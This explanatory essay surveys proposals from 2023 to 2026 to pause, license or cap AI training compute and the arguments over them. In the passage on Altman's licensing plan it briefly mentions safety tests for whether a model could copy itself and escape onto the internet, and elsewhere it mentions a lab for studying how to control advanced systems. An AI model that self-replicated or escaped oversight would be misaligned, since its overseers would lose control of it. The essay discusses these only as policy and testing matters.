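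The letter did not lead to a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. OpenAI's plans happened to fit part of the request. Sam Altman told senators in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, told the same hearing that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He preferred to pause the release of models to huge numbers of people until developers could make a good case that the models were safe.

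Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In his Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would cap the compute that anyone, including militaries, could use to train a model, and would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He gave no figure for the initial cap. Governments would also track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. The article came up at a White House press briefing, but no government adopted the cap.

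### Licences for the largest models

At that Senate hearing, on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Models would have to pass safety tests of, for example, whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.

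Altman's opening statement, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), suggested licensing and testing for both "development and release", so an unlicensed training run would have been illegal under that proposal. If the licence had covered only release, a company could still have trained a model of any size without releasing it.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what threshold the law should use. Altman said that an amount of compute would be the easiest, though perhaps not the best, and that the figure might have to go up or down as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A capability threshold would make it hard to license training, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until the developer has trained it, whereas an agency can check the planned compute before a run begins.

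Altman intended the scheme for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was not for the abilities models had then. His licence might therefore not have affected any 2023 model, even if Congress had created the agency that summer.

Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* objected that week that the licensing proposal was not ready. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, he instead stressed that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules, Fortune (2025) reports.

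Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman of the subcommittee that held the 2023 hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published their own plan in early September. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text, which is about a page long. An independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)". To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after its data properly and report harmful incidents.

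The senators went further than Altman by naming a model that already existed. Their plan also covered models of any size for risky uses such as facial recognition. It contained no compute figure and left open whether a company needed the licence before it began training. The requirement to test before deployment suggests a company might have been able to train first and apply later.

The framework was a plan for a law, not a bill. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET cited news reports that a bill would follow. A year later, AGORA still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted.

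### A treaty with a global cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the most precise proposal, a draft treaty with two thresholds. Member countries would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, developers would have to show that they followed rules on matters such as security and outside audits.

These thresholds are low. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, 10²⁴ operations on H100 chips cost about $1.4 million, and 10²¹ cost about $1,400. A single H100 would cross the lower threshold in a month, so the treaty would have regulated many university projects.

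The proposed ban would also have covered possessing and using systems above the threshold. Training GPT-4 had taken roughly twenty times the permitted compute, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw a model that millions of people were already using. GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ operations, would have remained legal but regulated.

The draft defined a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one. Developers do most of their training with shorter numbers, so a developer could have argued that hardly any of its operations counted toward the cap. Miotti cannot have intended this, and a drafter could fix it in a sentence.

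*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a treaty capping AI training compute to the governments preparing for the Bletchley summit. It suggested that the United States or Britain start with a national cap, which the US President could impose by executive order. Other countries would be offered the treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. Only a single international laboratory, called MAGIC, could train above the cap, to study how to control the resulting systems. Governments would also practise stopping AI in an emergency, for example by getting OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

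President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, but its threshold was a hundred times higher than the proposed cap, and it only required companies to report training runs above that threshold. The countries at the Bletchley summit did not agree to any limit on training. The table compares the main proposals from 2023.

| Proposal | Threshold | Legal form | Would it have forbidden training above some amount? |
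|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Voluntary pause, with a government moratorium as a fallback | Yes, for at least six months, if governments had stepped in |
| Yudkowsky, March | A falling ceiling on compute, no figure | Laws and international agreements | Yes |
| Altman, May | Capabilities or compute, no figure | Licences from a US agency | Yes, if the licence covered training |
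| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Models such as GPT-4, no figure | Licences from a US oversight body | Only if the licence had to come before training |
| Miotti's draft treaty, autumn | 10²⁴ operations | Treaty, with national bans | Yes |

None of these proposals reached a vote in a legislature. No known bill from before 2024, in Congress or at Westminster, would have capped training compute or spending. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills every two years, so an obscure one may have escaped notice, but it did not become law. The better-known bills had other aims. Senator Peter Welch, for example, told the May hearing that he would reintroduce a bill to create a commission for digital technology. In Britain, Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 that would have set up an AI authority. Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce EU laws, which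 the Commission drafts, and the amendments Parliament adopted to the AI Act in June 2023 contained no compute threshold.

### The argument for a cap

The case for capping compute rests on four claims:

1. Training with more compute produces more capable models.
2. More capable models are more dangerous.
3. Developers and governments can measure compute before and during training.
4. Governments can enforce a cap.

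Someone who accepts all four also needs a reason to think delay would help. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the usual reason, which is that making AI safe takes time and developers who move too fast will not have enough of it at each stage.

Few people dispute that more compute makes for more capable models within the same generation, but the comparison becomes less reliable as methods improve. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay on compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly to build policy on. She cites Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which much smaller models outperformed a year later, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. By the usual rule of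 six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small Llama took about 7 × 10²³. Miotti's treaty would therefore have banned Falcon but allowed the small Llama, even though the Llama model performed better.

Yudkowsky and Miotti both wanted the cap to fall over time because they expected better methods to weaken a fixed one. Suppose such methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. After three years, developers could train a model as good as GPT-4 under a cap of 10²⁴ operations. To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, governments would by then have to lower it to about 4 × 10²² operations, which cost around $50,000 at the chip prices used above, and if they kept lowering it, it would apply to hobbyists within a few more years.

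Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown looked at the same trend in a 2023 paper on compute efficiency. They found that as costs fall, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, but the largest spenders can also train better models than before, so they usually reach new abilities first. A cap could therefore still delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, even if it could not keep that ability rare for ever. The value of the delay depends on how people use it, and Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments use it to prepare defences.

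A model's danger depends partly on its capability, because a model that can find flaws in software helps criminals more than one that can't. It also depends on what the developer trains the model to do, who can use it and what safeguards it has. Hooker makes this point too, and it is why Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. Using compute this way justifies a threshold but not a cap, because a cap would ban a harmless large model without testing it.

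Miotti and Wasil reply that the tests are not good enough, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or a reliable test for each, and users often discover what a model can do long after its release. Testing a finished model is also too late if building it is itself dangerous. They would therefore require developers to prove safety first, as nuclear plant operators must, and they note that the US nuclear regulator sets a numerical limit on the extra cancer risk near a reactor.

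They admit that the comparison is weak in one respect, since AI experts do not know how to prove that an advanced model is safe. If a licence requires proof that nobody can supply, it works as a ban. People who think extinction is a serious possibility will accept a ban, while those who think it far-fetched will see a rule against useful products. Disagreement about the size of the risk probably explains more of the dispute over caps than anything about compute.

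Developers can estimate compute in advance and cloud companies can check it, so the main difficulty is deciding what to count. The uncertainties that affect the EU's threshold would matter more under a cap, because they could affect whether a company had committed an offence. A regulator could handle most of these uncertainties by leaving a margin, for instance by investigating any training run planned above half the limit. A training cap would also miss the computing that models do after training, and a margin would not fix that.

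A cap on training compute would have been easier to enforce in 2023 because only a few companies had the specialised chips for the largest runs, and they kept them in large data centres that were hard to hide. Future chips might also help. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on controlling advanced AI, describes hardware that could report its location, refuse to connect to unapproved chips, or stop after a licensed amount of training. Stopping after a licensed amount would enforce a cap on operations almost directly. But a government could not have relied on such features in 2023, because the chips in use had not been built for the purpose.

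A cap would be much harder to enforce abroad. Altman told the senators that America's influence over the chip supply chain, and the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, made global standards more practical than they sounded. Miotti and Wasil proposed export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a last resort, which readers debated on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that those were attacks by a nuclear power on countries without nuclear weapons, so they were little evidence of what would follow from bombing a data centre in China.

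A later proposal would control chips to deal with falling training costs. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests banning some research and making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Eight H100s would need ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilization. It concedes that the limit would hamper some interesting projects and that AI will not always need so much hardware.

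### Rivals abroad and large firms at home

The senators who discussed a pause in May 2023 mostly worried that other countries would get ahead. Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Altman raised the same concern when Welch asked him what could go wrong with a new agency, saying it might slow American companies so much that China or someone else made faster progress.

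This is a strong objection to a cap in one country, especially for people who mainly fear that a hostile government will get powerful AI first. It is weaker against a treaty, but only if countries comply with it. The objection also depends on rivals being close behind. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, but it would have to be confident about the size of its lead.

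The other common worry was that regulation would protect the companies it was meant to control. Marcus warned the hearing that rules could be so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Hawley said that American agencies usually come under the influence of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Altman agreed that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source developers should not be held back.

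The objection applies much more to licences than to caps. A licence has fixed costs, such as lawyers and audits, which a large company can spread over more customers. A cap directly restricts only those who can afford to exceed it, so smaller competitors could catch up with the leaders. A cap could still favour the leaders if it applied only to new training, because OpenAI would keep GPT-4 while nobody else could train an equally capable model. Miotti's proposed ban on possessing such models would have removed that advantage, but it would also have taken the models away from everyone who used them.

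### The reasons officials gave

The British government gave its reasons most clearly. On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter was making news, it published its white paper and promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reports. In October, Prime Minister Sunak said that nobody could yet write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Both statements were about AI law in general, so they only indirectly explain why Britain had no cap.

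In Washington, the documented reasons come from individual senators. Cory Booker told the May hearing that "nobody's pausing", because no body existed to enforce a pause and AI development was a race. Blumenthal doubted that a new agency would achieve much without scientific expertise, because the companies would "run circles around" it. Neither man was speaking for Congress, which never voted on a cap and so gave no reason for not adopting one. The text of Biden's order does not explain why it required reporting rather than a cap.

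Other explanations are plausible, but the statements above do not establish them. Companies with models to sell may have talked governments out of stricter rules, ministers may have feared losing investment to other countries, and officials may have seen no urgency while every known model had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. More than one of these may be true. Public opinion is not an obvious explanation. Miotti and Wasil cite a poll in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, though the poll came from an institute that campaigns on AI policy, and respondents might not accept the drawbacks of a particular law.

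### Proposals to block or slow training in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not propose a figure for a cap.

In June of that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let the government block the deployment, but not the training, of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In September Amodei argued for slowing AI development, and Altman and Musk responded favourably.

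*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

A power to block training would be a stronger restriction than anything in Biden's order. It would not be a cap, because the government would act on the danger of a run rather than its size. A company with a safe plan could use as much compute as it liked. The waiting period would delay a company without limiting its compute use afterwards.

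The old objection about large firms has returned with more force because one of them made the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed in September that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think its chief executive should set the pace. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Their suspicion is reasonable, but a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule wrong. A better test is whether the law would restrain Anthropic as much as its competitors, which depends on details that Congress would have to write.

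None of this is law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled under a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have called for an AI bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.
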